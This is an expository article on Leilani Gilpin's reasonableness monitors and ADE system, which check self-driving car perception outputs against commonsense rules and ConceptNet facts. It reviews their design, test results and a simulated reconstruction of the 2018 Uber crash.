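# Leilani Gilpin's reasonableness monitors: checking machine perception against common sense

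## Why perception systems need a plausibility check, and the older ideas the monitors use

A reasonableness monitor is a program that checks whether the output of another program, usually a perception system, makes sense. One such system is the software in a self-driving car that turns camera images into labels or short sentences describing the scene. Without access to the image, the monitor compares each description with a store of everyday knowledge and a set of rules. It then marks the description as reasonable or unreasonable and prints a reason.

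Some reports from a perception system are implausible enough to distrust without seeing the image. Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, the doctoral thesis behind most of this work, gives the example of a vision system that reports a mailbox crossing the street. A monitor labels that report unreasonable because crossing a street requires movement and a mailbox cannot move on its own. She also mentions an elephant in the sky, and a single object labeled "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle", as in the March 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

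Leilani Gilpin finished the thesis at MIT in 2020 under Gerald Jay Sussman and Lalana Kagal. Gilpin then worked as a research scientist at Sony AI and now teaches computer science at UC Santa Cruz.

Gilpin starts from the premise that testing cannot cover every way a complicated machine might go wrong. A pedestrian who looks both ways before crossing can still be killed by a meteorite (she puts the lifetime odds of dying that way at 1 in 1,600,000). The monitors are meant to complement testing with a last, quick check while the machine is running, aimed at mistakes that a person would never make. Statistical methods such as out-of-distribution detection flag inputs unlike the training data, whereas a monitor flags outputs that make no sense, even when the input was ordinary.

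### Checking the output and nothing else

Engineers already had programs that diagnose faults, but those programs need a model of the mechanism. Gilpin built such a model for parts of a car. In her model, when a tyre loses air, the axle moves closer to the road, the rolling radius shrinks and the wheel turns faster. A program with that rule can work backwards from a fast-turning wheel to low pressure and list the steps it took.

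Gilpin saw no way to write such a model for a deep neural network that labels images. Sometimes the network is uninterpretable, so its engineers can inspect it and still not find a reason for a particular label. Sometimes it is proprietary, and the supplier keeps its workings secret. Both cases make mistakes hard to diagnose, and the term "opaque subsystem" covers both. It means a component whose output others can read but whose inner workings they cannot inspect or understand. She therefore assumes as little as possible about what happens inside and works from the output.

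This means that an engineer could, in principle, replace the network and keep the monitor, as long as the new network reports in the same form. It also means that the monitor misses plausible errors. If a dog crosses the road and the network reports a child crossing it, the monitor won't flag the error, because children do cross roads. Gilpin acknowledges this problem for image captions, which can describe a sensible scene that isn't the one in the photograph, and she expects such mistakes to be much harder to catch.

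Gilpin's definitions of "error" and "failure", which follow the software engineering literature, help show where the monitors fit in a larger machine. An error is an incorrect internal state, while a failure is incorrect behaviour that has consequences and can be observed from outside. Her example is an off-by-one error, in which a loop runs one time too many or too few. If the extra step changes a memory location that no other part of the program uses, there is only an error, but if it overwrites a value that a safety-critical process depends on, there is a failure.

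A monitor can read only the vision system's outputs, but it can still detect internal errors because those outputs are internal to the car. A wrong label that goes no further than the car's software is an error, and if the car brakes hard because of it, that is a failure. Gilpin uses the monitors to catch local errors. To handle system-wide failures, she later designed ADE (Anomaly Detection through Explanations), which covers a whole machine and gives each part its own monitor.

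She similarly distinguishes a justification from an explanation. A justification states whether something is right or reasonable, while an explanation also describes causes, context or consequences, and so answers a "why" question. By this standard the monitor's remark about the mailbox is a justification, because it gives a good reason to distrust the label but does not identify what in the network or the image produced it. Gilpin does not apply the distinction very strictly, and her chapter on the monitors calls their output "explanations" throughout. The distinction is still useful, because readers can easily mistake a fluent sentence about mailboxes for an account of what went wrong inside the network.

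### Parts that watch other parts

The monitors began as a more ambitious idea about whole machines. In *Reasonableness Monitors*, a two-page paper for the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Gilpin (2018) proposed that each part of a machine should keep track of the parts it works with and be able to explain their behaviour in terms of their shared goal. If a part cannot explain what another is doing, that is evidence that some part has failed, that an attacker has subverted it, or that communication between parts has broken down. The checks happen while the machine runs, and Gilpin hoped they would make machines more secure as well as more robust.

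A part's failure to explain its neighbour's output is evidence of an error but doesn't prove one, because the part may lack the relevant knowledge. Gaps in a monitor's knowledge will make it flag plausible outputs, and mistakes in that knowledge will let implausible ones through.

Gilpin traces the idea of parts that monitor each other to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky (1994) argued that much of what experts know is what not to do, and that programs built from positive rules ("if X happens, do Y") leave this out. One remedy he suggested was to divide a mind into an A-brain, which connects to the outside world, and a B-brain, which connects only to the A-brain. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it stop and try something else. If A focuses too much on detail, B pushes it towards a broader view. Minsky compared B to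 a management consultant, who can assess a client's strategy without understanding the details of the client's profession. He also described this arrangement in *B-Brains*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*.

A reasonableness monitor only loosely resembles Minsky's B-brain. In both, one part does the work and a separate, simpler part checks for signs that the work has gone wrong. But the B-brain can observe what goes on inside A and doesn't need knowledge of the outside world, whereas Gilpin's monitor can't see inside the system it checks and needs a great deal of knowledge about mailboxes, streets and animals.

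Gilpin also cites Minsky's suppressor-agents and censor-agents. In *Suppressors*, another section of the book, Minsky explains that suppressor-agents wait until a bad idea has formed and then block the action, while censor-agents step in earlier, at the states of mind that usually lead to the bad idea. He thought waiting was inefficient. A monitor around an opaque network can only act as a suppressor, because the finished output is the first thing it can read.

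### Schank's primitive acts

A monitor needs a way to cover the many sentences a vision system might produce with a manageable number of rules. For this, Gilpin used Conceptual Dependency, a theory of meaning that Roger Schank developed around 1970 so that computers could understand ordinary language. Schank's main claim in his 1972 journal article on the theory, as Furcy (1999) summarises it, is that language rests on a base of concepts that different languages share, and that understanding a sentence means finding the concepts it expresses. In this theory, syntax does little more than point to the meaning.

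Schank, Goldman and colleagues (1972), in *Primitive Concepts Underlying Verbs of Thought*, required that any two utterances with the same meaning have the same representation. To achieve this, they broke verbs down into a few basic acts, each with an actor, an object and other roles such as a direction or an instrument. They took "act" literally, so in "John hurt Mary", hurting is not an act, because it names the state Mary ended up in. They represented the sentence as "John did something, and this caused Mary to be hurt", which leaves John's act unspecified.

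Take one of Gilpin's own sentences, "Lisa kicked the ball". The definitions that Schank, in *The Primitive ACTs of Conceptual Dependency*, gave in 1975 break it down as follows:

- Lisa (the actor) applies a force to the ball (the object) in some direction. This is the act PROPEL.
- She does so by moving her foot. This is the act MOVE, and it serves as the instrument of the PROPEL.
- If the ball travels as a result, and Lisa meant it to, the ball also changes location. This is the act PTRANS.

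"Lisa gave the ball a kick" should get the same analysis, although its verb is "give". Gilpin's program could not do this kind of compound analysis itself, so she entered the breakdowns of "kick" and a few other verbs by hand.

By 1975 Schank used twelve acts. Some were mental, such as MTRANS, the transfer of information that underlies "tell" and "remember". Gilpin kept six physical ones, reasoning that descriptions of images mostly report physical actions. Her definitions are slightly broader than Schank's, whose INGEST, for instance, applies only to animals.

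| Primitive | Event it stands for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| INGEST | A thing goes from the outside to the inside of another thing | eating, breathing |
| EXPEL | A thing goes from the inside to the outside of another thing | a surgeon removing a bullet |
| GRASP | A thing takes hold of another thing or becomes attached to it | grabbing |
| MOVE | A thing moves part of its own body | swinging a foot |
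| PROPEL | A thing applies a force to another thing or strikes it | pushing, pulling |
| PTRANS | A thing changes its location | going, flying |

In practice there are five, because Gilpin merged MOVE and PTRANS. She had trouble finding a reliable way for the program to choose between them for a given verb.

A small set of acts avoids repetition. Many verbs describe one thing striking another, and Schank could record what tends to follow (damage, a change of place) once, under PROPEL, instead of once for every verb. He added a new act only if it brought inferences that no existing act covered. A monitor likewise needs just one rule that only something animate can MOVE, which then applies to crossing, walking, running and any other verb the program files under that act.

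The rule also comes from Schank, whose scheme requires actors to be animate and objects to be physical. Schank and colleagues made an exception for natural forces, which may PROPEL things. Gilpin's monitors use this exception, so a storm can reasonably push a tree into a car. Schank took a structure that broke the rules as a sign that someone had analysed the sentence badly, as with "hurt". Gilpin instead assumes that the analysis is right and concludes that the report is wrong. This is a much stronger use of the same constraints, and it depends on the program's analysis of the sentence being correct.

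Schank treated his list as provisional. In 1972 it included "hit", "go" and "smell" as basic acts, but all three were gone by 1975. He reported that colleagues mostly accepted the principle of primitive acts but were uneasy about the particular set he proposed. He also conceded that some verbs, such as "drive", have no simple meaning in these terms. He rendered "drive" as a PTRANS by means of a PROPEL plus a "script" of routine knowledge. This is slightly awkward for Gilpin, who uses the theory in a monitor for cars. She answers that six physical acts account for most actions, and that primitives of physical change suit driving better than the alternatives.

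### ConceptNet

Schank's rules say that whatever moves must be animate. They do not say whether a mailbox is. For facts of that sort the monitors consult ConceptNet, a free public network of everyday concepts. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe it as a graph: the nodes are words and phrases, and each link between two nodes (an edge) carries the name of a relation. They write a fact as a triple, with the relation in the middle:

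- (dog, HasA, tail)
- (wheel, PartOf, car)
- (car, UsedFor, driving)

ConceptNet has 36 core relations. The most important one for a monitor is IsA, which places a thing in a broader category. Version 5.5 has more than 21 million edges between more than 8 million nodes, about 1.5 million of which are English.

The network holds somewhat less common sense than those totals suggest. Wiktionary, the collaborative dictionary, supplies 18.1 million of the edges and most of the vocabulary in other languages. Much of the everyday knowledge comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a project that collected simple facts from the public, and from online games that collect such facts from players. Speer and colleagues also note that rarer words tend to have only vague links such as RelatedTo, which give little help in deciding what a thing can do. Gilpin considered Cyc, a much older and more formal knowledge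 base, but researchers had run into serious difficulties using it with ordinary language.

Two properties of ConceptNet cause problems for a monitor. First, a node usually represents a word in all its senses, so "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one node, and a chain of edges can start in one sense and continue in another. Second, and more seriously, none of the 36 core relations records that a thing *cannot* do something. ConceptNet is a collection of positive facts, and it mostly lacks the negative knowledge that Minsky thought so important. The monitor has to infer that knowledge from missing links. If it finds no link between "mailbox" and any category of thing that can move, it treats the gap as a contradiction. This works for a mailbox, but it would produce a false alarm for an animal that nobody had entered as an animal.

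Schank's acts also fit awkwardly with ConceptNet, because the acts are supposed to be independent of any language and ConceptNet's nodes are words. Gilpin lists this mismatch among her concerns about the system. She connects the two through anchor points, broad ConceptNet concepts such as "animal" or "vehicle" that she picked by hand to sort the words of a description.

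## 2018: the first monitor, for scene descriptions

The first working monitor checked single sentences like those that image-captioning software produces. Gilpin, Macbeth and Florentine presented it as a wrapper around such software in *Monitoring Scene Understanders with Conceptual Primitive Decomposition and Commonsense Knowledge* (2018). Its rules come from Schank's primitive acts, and most of its facts come from ConceptNet. Gilpin's thesis describes the procedure and includes parts of the code.

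### From a sentence to a verdict

A description must contain at least a subject and a verb, as in "A mailbox crossed the street". The program first runs a standard tagger from NLTK, a Python toolkit for processing language, which labels "mailbox" and "street" as nouns and "crossed" as a verb. It then uses a grammar of six patterns to group the tagged words into phrases. One pattern builds a noun phrase from an optional "a", "the" or "his", any adjectives, and the nouns that follow. The mailbox sentence yields an actor ("a mailbox"), a verb ("crossed") and an object ("the street").

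None of the six patterns covers subordinate clauses, but the one real photo caption that Gilpin prints as a parsing example has one, in which a man looks at his phone while standing next to a motorcycle. The caption also has two verbs, and neither looking nor standing fits any of the six physical acts well.

The next step is to decide which primitive act the verb expresses. The program reduces "crossed" to "cross" and searches ConceptNet for chains of IsA links that lead from "cross" to one of these anchor words:

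- INGEST: eat, drink, ingest
- EXPEL: expel
- GRASP: grasp, grab
- MOVE: move, action, go
- PROPEL: propel, hit

The monitor picks the primitive whose anchor word takes the fewest IsA steps to reach. For "cross" this is MOVE, which here includes PTRANS. Gilpin chose the anchor words partly for how well ConceptNet covers them. "Ingest" has very few links there, so she added "eat" and "drink". "Action" is much broader than the other anchor words, and it probably matches some verbs that don't describe movement.

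The monitor skips this search for the few verbs that Gilpin broke down by hand. "Kick", for instance, is a PROPEL followed by a MOVE, which makes the printed reason longer but doesn't change the verdict.

The program then sorts the actor and the object under a second set of anchor points. For each act, Gilpin lists which of them can serve as the actor and which as the object:

| Act | Possible actors | Possible objects |
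|---|---|---|
| INGEST | person, animal, vehicle | animal, plant, object |
| EXPEL | person, animal, vehicle | none |
| GRASP | person, animal, vehicle, object | person, animal, plant, object |
| MOVE | person, animal, vehicle | person, animal, vehicle, plant, object |
| PROPEL | person, animal, vehicle, weather, confusion | person, animal, vehicle, plant, object |

An eighth anchor point, "place", can fill neither role. Vehicles have their own anchor point because, unlike most other manufactured things, they move. Gilpin assumes that a human is controlling the vehicle. Each anchor point has to be broad enough to cover many nouns but narrow enough that everything under it can do roughly the same things.

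The test itself is short. Write P for the primitive act, Actors(P) for the anchor points that can perform it, and Objects(P) for those that it can be done to. A description is reasonable only if

anchor(actor) ∈ Actors(P) **and** anchor(object) ∈ Objects(P).

If either half fails, the monitor reports a contradiction and labels the description unreasonable. A noun may have links to several anchor points, and one suitable link is enough to pass.

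"Mailbox" falls under "object", and an object can be the actor only in GRASP. The verb requires an actor that can MOVE, so the sentence fails the first half of the test and the monitor judges it "unreasonable". The monitor then prints a reason built from the rule that failed. For a similar sentence about a laptop, the reason begins, "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own."

"A man pushes the wind" fails because the program finds no link from "wind" to anything that can be the object of a PROPEL, the category that includes "push". The actor is acceptable because "man" falls under "person".

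The street doesn't affect the mailbox verdict, but it would affect the verdict on an ordinary sentence such as "a woman crossed the street". If the program classed "street" as a place, it would reject that sentence, because under the table's rules a place can't be the object of any act. The sentence passes only if the program classes "street" as a plain object or treats it as the direction of the movement, a separate role that a place can fill. The street is the object in the log Gilpin prints for "a wall crossing the street", but that log comes from a later version of the monitor.

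Another problem with the table is that nothing can be the object of EXPEL. If the program applied the table literally, it would reject Gilpin's own example of EXPEL, a surgeon removing a bullet. The table also lets an object GRASP things, presumably because her definition of GRASP includes becoming attached to something, so "a mailbox grabbed a dog" counts as reasonable. A few edits would fix both problems once someone noticed them.

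### How the lookup handles unfamiliar words

Before querying ConceptNet, Gilpin's published code for sorting nouns checks whether the phrase contains the name of an anchor point, as "farm animal" does. If so, the program uses that anchor point. Otherwise, it searches ConceptNet starting from the last word of a multi-word phrase, so "mail truck" counts as a kind of truck.

If ConceptNet has IsA links for the word but none of them leads to an anchor point, the code assigns a default, apparently "object", judging by a comment in the code. This default is cautious for actors, since an object can do almost nothing, but lenient for things acted on, since an object can undergo four of the five acts. With that default, the monitor would reject the man pushing the wind only if ConceptNet placed wind under weather or had no IsA links for it.

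### Adding a hurricane

Some events that are impossible in ordinary conditions are unremarkable in a storm, so the monitor also reads prepositional phrases. In "a mailbox crossed the street in a hurricane", the grammar picks out "in a hurricane" and the program stores it as context. Gilpin entered hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods by hand as extreme conditions, so the program can recognise the hurricane without ConceptNet.

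A hurricane can push things, so the program changes the primitive from MOVE to PROPEL and treats the mailbox as the thing the hurricane moves, rather than as something that moves itself. Weather can be the actor in a PROPEL and an object can be the thing propelled, so both parts of the test now pass and the verdict becomes "reasonable".

As Gilpin describes it, context can make the monitor accept a description it would otherwise reject, but can't make it reject one it would otherwise accept. A man eating a sandwich in a tornado would therefore be reasonable, since people eat and sandwiches are edible. Context can also make the monitor accept unlikely events. An earthquake is on the list, so the monitor would presumably accept a mailbox crossing the street during one, although an earthquake is much more likely to knock a mailbox over than to carry it across a road.

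### Descriptions of virtual rooms

Many descriptions of scenes contain no action. *Reasonable Perception* (Gilpin, Zaman and colleagues, 2018), a two-page companion paper for a conference on human-robot interaction, applied the idea to descriptions of virtual rooms. People looked around virtual-reality scenes and said what they saw, while the researchers recorded their speech, gaze and acceleration along with the images. The researchers wanted to link the objects in a scene with the actions someone could perform on them, and virtual reality was a safe place to test this.

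One input described a white table with a few books on it. The monitor classified this description as reasonable and output two reasons: books are usually found in the same places as tables, and tables are usually made of materials that can be white.

Neither reason involves a primitive act. The first seems to use AtLocation, the ConceptNet relation for where things are usually found, and the second depends on what tables are made of. So the general approach can cover still scenes if someone supplies rules for location and material as well as action. These rules are weaker, though. The fact that books and tables are found together would equally support accepting a table resting on a few books. The example also tests only whether the monitor accepts a sensible description, because a person was describing a table that was there.

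### One hundred descriptions

Gilpin had no deployed vision system to test the monitor on, so she wrote 100 descriptions herself, drawing on interviews with potential customers. Half were reasonable and half were not, and she varied the verbs, subjects, objects and contexts. She labeled each one and compared her labels with the monitor's verdicts, which were wrong in 18 cases:

| Gilpin's label | Monitor accepted | Monitor flagged |
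|---|---|---|
| Reasonable (50) | 40 | 10 |
| Unreasonable (50) | 8 | 42 |

The monitor flagged 10 reasonable descriptions, a false alarm rate of 20%. It accepted 8 unreasonable ones and caught the other 84%.

With samples of 50, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33% for the false-alarm rate and from about 71% to 92% for the detection rate. These intervals assume that the sentences were a random sample of what a vision system would report, which they weren't. The same person wrote the rules, the sentences and the correct answers, so the test mostly measures how well the program reproduces her judgement. That is a sensible first check, but it gives little evidence of how the monitor would perform on the road.

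Gilpin traced 14 of the 18 mistakes to ConceptNet and the other 4 to the parser. ConceptNet's links caused 8 of the false alarms and 6 of the missed errors.

The missed error she discusses in detail is "a hamburger crossing the street". The monitor accepted this description because it classified a hamburger as an animal, which can move on its own. ConceptNet contained the links (hamburger, IsA, food) and (food, IsA, animal), and the program chained them together. The second link is false as a general statement, and was probably added because people eat animals.

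Gilpin calls the judgement wrong but the reasoning sound. A logician would call it "valid", because a sound argument also needs true premises. Her point still holds, since the rule worked correctly and the false fact came from the database.

Because one suitable link is enough to pass, a single bad link can let an absurd description through, even if the word's other links are good. If the program followed only one IsA link, it would no longer reach "animal" from "hamburger". But if ConceptNet listed beagles only as dogs, the program would also fail to reach "animal" from "beagle", and would flag a description of a beagle crossing the road.

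The printed reason makes this kind of mistake easier to find than the verdict "reasonable" alone would, because anyone who reads that a hamburger is an animal can tell that something is wrong. But the reason leaves out the step through "food", so an engineer would still have to look up the chain to know which link to delete.

### What the error rates would mean in use

Half of the test descriptions were unreasonable. A vision system that was good enough to put in a car would produce far fewer, and this changes what a flag is worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one description in 1,000 is implausible and that the monitor performs exactly as it did in the test. Out of 100,000 descriptions:

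- 100 are implausible, and the monitor flags 84 of them.
- 99,900 are plausible, and the monitor flags 19,980 of them.

That makes 20,064 flags, of which 84 are right, or about one in 240. At ten descriptions a second, the car would get two false alarms a second.

The monitor needs to raise fewer false alarms; better detection would barely help. If it caught every implausible description but still flagged 20% of the plausible ones, about one flag in 200 would be right. For half of the flags to be right at the present detection rate, it could flag no more than about one plausible description in 1,200.

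The real figure might be a good deal better than one in 240. Gilpin deliberately varied her vocabulary, while a car's vision system mostly reports cars, people and traffic lights, which ConceptNet should cover better than rarer things. Many of the false alarms would also be repeats. If a missing link made the monitor flag every scooter, adding one fact would stop all those alarms. But a real captioning system would produce clumsier sentences than Gilpin's, and the parser would probably make more mistakes on them.

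The harm from a false alarm depends on how the car responds. A car that braked at every flag would be undriveable, but one that only gave the flagged label less weight could tolerate many more false alarms.

The 2018 monitor gives only a yes-or-no verdict, so an engineer cannot adjust how strict it is. A man pushing the wind and a mailbox crossing the street get the same verdict, although the first could be a clumsy description of someone walking into a strong wind. Gilpin thinks reasonableness should be a score, and by 2020 she was experimenting with GloVe, a method that represents words as lists of numbers so that a program can measure how close two words are in meaning. With a score, an engineer could set the threshold to suit the situation and accept more missed errors in return for fewer false alarms.

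The other limit is that nobody had tried the monitor on machine-written captions. Gilpin (2019) says in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* that she had simplified the captioning task for demonstration, and she repeats this in her thesis a year later. The test therefore doesn't show how often a captioning network makes mistakes the monitor can catch. If such mistakes are rare, most of the monitor's flags could be false alarms, even with a better parser and a much better database.

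## 2019 to 2021: from a single monitor to a whole vehicle

The 2018 monitor could check only descriptions of scenes, because Gilpin had designed its rules and its way of storing information for that task. In 2019 she rebuilt it so that an engineer could attach it to a different system by supplying new facts and rules. In *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, Gilpin and Kagal (2019) present the new version as an add-on that catches rare mistakes the machine's training data may not cover, without changing the machine itself. They tried it on scene descriptions and on a self-driving car's plans, such as going forward at a yellow light.

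### One format for facts and rules

The general version stores its data in RDF (Resource Description Framework), a standard format for exchanging data on the web. RDF, like ConceptNet, expresses facts as triples. Gilpin's workshop paper from the same year shows how the program stores "a wall crossing the street". Slightly simplified, the triples are:

- (my_actor, phrase, "a wall")
- (my_object, phrase, "the street")
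- (move, actor, my_actor)
- (move, object, my_object)
- (move, verb, "cross")

For scene descriptions, the program still fills in these triples by parsing the sentence and looking up anchor points. For driving plans, it must also record the car's current state and planned next state, along with traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. Gilpin added driving actions such as yield, turn and stop.

The rules are written in AIR ("AMORD in RDF"), a language modelled on AMORD, a problem-solving program from the 1970s that Gerald Jay Sussman, later Gilpin's supervisor, helped to write. Whenever AIR draws an inference, it records which rule and which facts it used. A Python script turns this record into an English sentence, so the printed reason reflects how the monitor reached its verdict. The records are also in RDF, so another program can reason about them.

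### Traffic rules

Gilpin took the driving rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. According to her thesis, a script picked out sentences containing words such as "if" and "because" and turned them into 221 rules, which she cut to 90. The workshop paper prints the rule for pedestrians, which in plain English reads:

- If a pedestrian is in the path of my car, record "Pedestrian detected" and mark the car as not complying with the safe-driving policy.
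- Otherwise, record "No obstructions" and mark the car as complying.

The thesis prints a version of the rule with the two verdicts swapped, so that a car complies only when someone is in its way. This is presumably a mistake, but the monitor would apply it the same way as the correct rule.

Even the correct version of the rule doesn't include what the car plans to do, so on its own it would reject a car that had stopped to let the pedestrian cross. Other rules have to cover the car's plans. In one of Gilpin's sample outputs, the monitor accepts waiting at a green light because there is a pedestrian in the road.

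To test the driving rules, Gilpin combined four states of the traffic light (red, yellow, green or no light), three motions (forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor agreed with her labels on all 24 combinations. She thought this unsurprising with so few cases, and a lookup table with 24 rows would have done as well. The monitor was also given the correct colour of the light and told correctly whether a pedestrian was present, so the test included none of the perception errors that the monitors are meant to catch.

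Some of the right answers are also debatable. The monitor rejects going forward on yellow because yellow means "stop if safe". But a car too close to the junction to stop safely should keep going, and the 24 cases include neither speed nor distance. Gilpin and Kagal expected that a working vehicle would need more complex rules and that accuracy might fall. The general version was right on 82% of the 100 scene descriptions, the same as the original monitor.

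Gilpin also tried to have the monitor learn rules, using a small robot car that drove past coloured cones standing in for traffic lights. When an unexpected order of colours, such as red straight after green, kept appearing in the log, the program wrote a new rule that allowed it. Gilpin warns that a car that repeatedly saw emergency vehicles drive through red lights could learn a rule allowing it to do the same, so she wants a person to check new rules.

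### Asking people whether the reasons convinced them

Gilpin recruited 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate 40 of the monitor's explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Half the explanations were about driving plans and half about scenes, with equal numbers of "reasonable" and "unreasonable" verdicts.

The mean rating was 3.94, and every explanation averaged more than 3.5. (One of Gilpin's posters gives the mean as 3.97.) The workers rated explanations of "reasonable" verdicts a little higher than those of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations of scenes a little higher than those of driving plans. Neither difference was statistically significant.

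People can find an explanation convincing when it is wrong. Later in her thesis, Gilpin repeats a warning from the researcher Bernease Herman that relying on human ratings can lead designers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin adds that she considers it unethical to simplify the description of a complex system to increase trust in it. In her own survey, she asked only about persuasiveness, so Herman's warning applies to it.

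A more informative survey would have included some mistaken verdicts and checked whether people noticed. If most workers gave a low rating to the claim that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own, that would be evidence that the printed reasons help people catch the monitor's errors. By 2020 Gilpin favoured testing explanations on tasks that a person or machine could not complete without them.

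### ADE: a monitor for each part

A monitor around one component can cast doubt on that component, but it can't settle a disagreement between two components. With ADE, Gilpin tried to settle such disagreements in a simplified self-driving car. ADE has separate monitors for the vision system, the LiDAR (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses) and "tactics", her name for steering, brakes and power. She modelled it on human committees, whose members can notice and correct each other's bad work.

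The vision system produces labels, the LiDAR a cloud of points, and the controls streams of numbers. ADE first translates all of these into simple statements, such as that an object is large and moving. Each monitor then checks the statements from its own part of the vehicle against its own rules. The tactics monitor, for instance, has a rule against stopping suddenly at high speed. If no rule supports an output, the monitor marks it as unreasonable and recommends giving it less weight.

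The explanation synthesizer collects the justifications and prints a summary if they are consistent. If they conflict, it arranges the reasons in a tree and works out which part to discount. An engineer can query the tree afterwards, for example to find out what would have changed the conclusion. This requires statements about other statements, which Gilpin could not express in plain RDF triples, so ADE gives each triple an index number that other triples can refer to.

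To settle conflicts, Gilpin ranked four goals: passenger safety, the passengers' feeling of safety, their comfort, and efficiency. She implemented only passenger safety, which depends on the definition of a threat. In a slightly simplified notation, an object x is a threat in state s when

threat(x, s) ⇔ moving(x, s) ∧ near(x, s) ∧ large(x, s).

If t is the state that follows s, the passenger is safe between them if

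velocity(s) = velocity(t) **and** no object is a threat in s or t.

Velocity here is a rough description such as "fast" and "forward", so small adjustments don't count as changes.

An object has to meet all three conditions to be a threat. A broken-down truck in the lane isn't moving, so it would not count as a threat under the rule, although hitting it could kill everyone in the car. Gilpin writes that a car should stop for any large object it cannot identify, but her formal rule is narrower. The goal covers only the people inside the car. It protects pedestrians indirectly, as large moving objects to avoid, and a small child might not count as large.

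### The Uber crash in simulation

Gilpin's main demonstration of ADE uses the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Gilpin and her colleagues used the investigators' preliminary report to recreate the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. CARLA could not show a person walking with a bicycle, so Gilpin adjusted the LiDAR data by hand to match the bicycle's length. She also entered the vision system's changing labels herself, so the demonstration tests ADE's reasoning on inputs she chose.

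The monitors gave these justifications:

- Vision: unreasonable. Common sense supports no similarity between a vehicle, a bike and an unknown object, except that they can be in the same place. Discount this output.
- LiDAR: reasonable. There is a large moving object, and the car should avoid it.
- Tactics: reasonable. The car has been going fast and straight for the last ten seconds, and it should proceed.

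The object detected by the LiDAR met the definition of a threat, so proceeding would violate passenger safety. The synthesizer relied on the LiDAR and recommended that the car veer and slow down, because it was going too fast to stop suddenly. The synthesizer also kept the vision system's indication that something was there, which all the labels supported even though they contradicted each other.

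The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash, gives a different account of which sensor was confused:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle.
- From 5.2 seconds, classifications based on the LiDAR switched between "other" and "vehicle", and at 2.6 seconds changed to "bicycle".
- At 1.5 seconds the classification was "other" again, and the software planned to steer around her to the right.
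- At 1.2 seconds it was "bicycle", now directly in the car's path. The software recognised an emergency and, as designed, held back from braking for one second.
- The car hit her at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian.

So the changing labels came from the LiDAR, which is the reliable sensor in Gilpin's simulation. A monitor could still have flagged the changes seconds before the crash, since vehicles don't turn into bicycles. But ADE would have had more trouble determining what to trust instead. Its threat rule requires a moving object, and Uber's software repeatedly treated Herzberg as stationary because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever the label changed. ADE would have had to calculate her movement from the LiDAR's raw measurements, without relying on Uber's labels.

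The advice to veer also leaves out the direction. Herzberg was walking from the driver's left to right, and Uber's plan to pass her on the right became impossible within 0.3 seconds. With an early warning, the car could have stopped. It was about 243 feet from her 3.9 seconds before impact, and at 45 mph it would have needed roughly 140 feet to stop, braking no harder than Uber's software allowed and including the time for the brakes to build up. Whether ADE would have warned the car by then depends on how close an object has to be to count as near.

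Gilpin attributes the crash to failed communication between the car's parts. The NTSB instead determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also found that Uber had added the one-second delay because the company feared false alarms.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, a much simpler fix than ADE. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is Uber's own estimate, but it suggests that the crash isn't strong evidence that vehicles need commonsense reasoning.

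### Mistakes added to real driving data

For a larger test, Gilpin used nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore in which people have carefully labeled the objects. The labels were too clean for her purposes, so she damaged them. In each frame she altered about half the objects, either by replacing the label or by changing the recorded size. She ran the test ten times on a small version of the data set with 18,538 annotations (labeled objects) and averaged the results:

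| Setting | Correct judgements | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Passenger safety first | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Always preferring one subsystem reduced the missed errors but slightly increased the false alarms. The safety priority reduced both.

Each row adds up to 100%, so the false positives and negatives are shares of all annotations. About half the annotations were intact, so the best setting flagged nearly 10% of the intact ones and missed about 3% of the altered ones. At that rate, a frame with 69 correctly labeled objects would produce six or seven false alarms. The real number may be lower, because the output Gilpin prints for one such frame contains none.

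The missed-error figure is surprisingly low given how small some of the alterations were. Gilpin wanted near misses, so she changed sizes by a random amount between zero and two standard deviations. Many of the resized objects would still be an ordinary size, and a size check should miss them. Perhaps she altered few sizes compared with labels, or used a standard deviation that covered many kinds of object. The replaced labels were probably easier to catch than real mistakes, because a vision network is more likely to confuse a car with a van than a person with a traffic cone.

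Gilpin's printed example is of that unlikely kind. She relabeled a pedestrian as a traffic cone, and ADE flagged the label because the object was too tall for a cone. That reason is sensible and easy for a person to check. But the output then reads "Ignoring objects detected to the right," which is where the pedestrian was. In the Uber simulation, ADE discounted the label but still acted on the presence of an object, whereas the printed response here would discard both. A car that followed this response could be in more danger than one that accepted the traffic cone label.

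The test compared ADE's settings only with each other, and all the mistakes were artificial. Gilpin had hoped to use real mistakes made by the leading programs in the nuScenes competitions, but most were not open source and she couldn't find a suitable trained model.

*Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) was presented at a data science conference in Porto that October. Its abstract describes ADE with the same synthesizer and ranking of goals as the thesis and gives no new figures. The design seems to have stayed the same, since Gilpin used the same threat rule and the same advice for the Uber crash in a talk the following month, *Explaining Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, 2021).

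In the talk, she still listed real errors among the ways to evaluate ADE. She noted that data on failures is scarce, partly because it would be unethical to drive cars into dangerous situations to collect it. She proposed generating images of confusing scenes instead, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A good monitor should infer that unlit lights moving with a truck are not a signal to stop.

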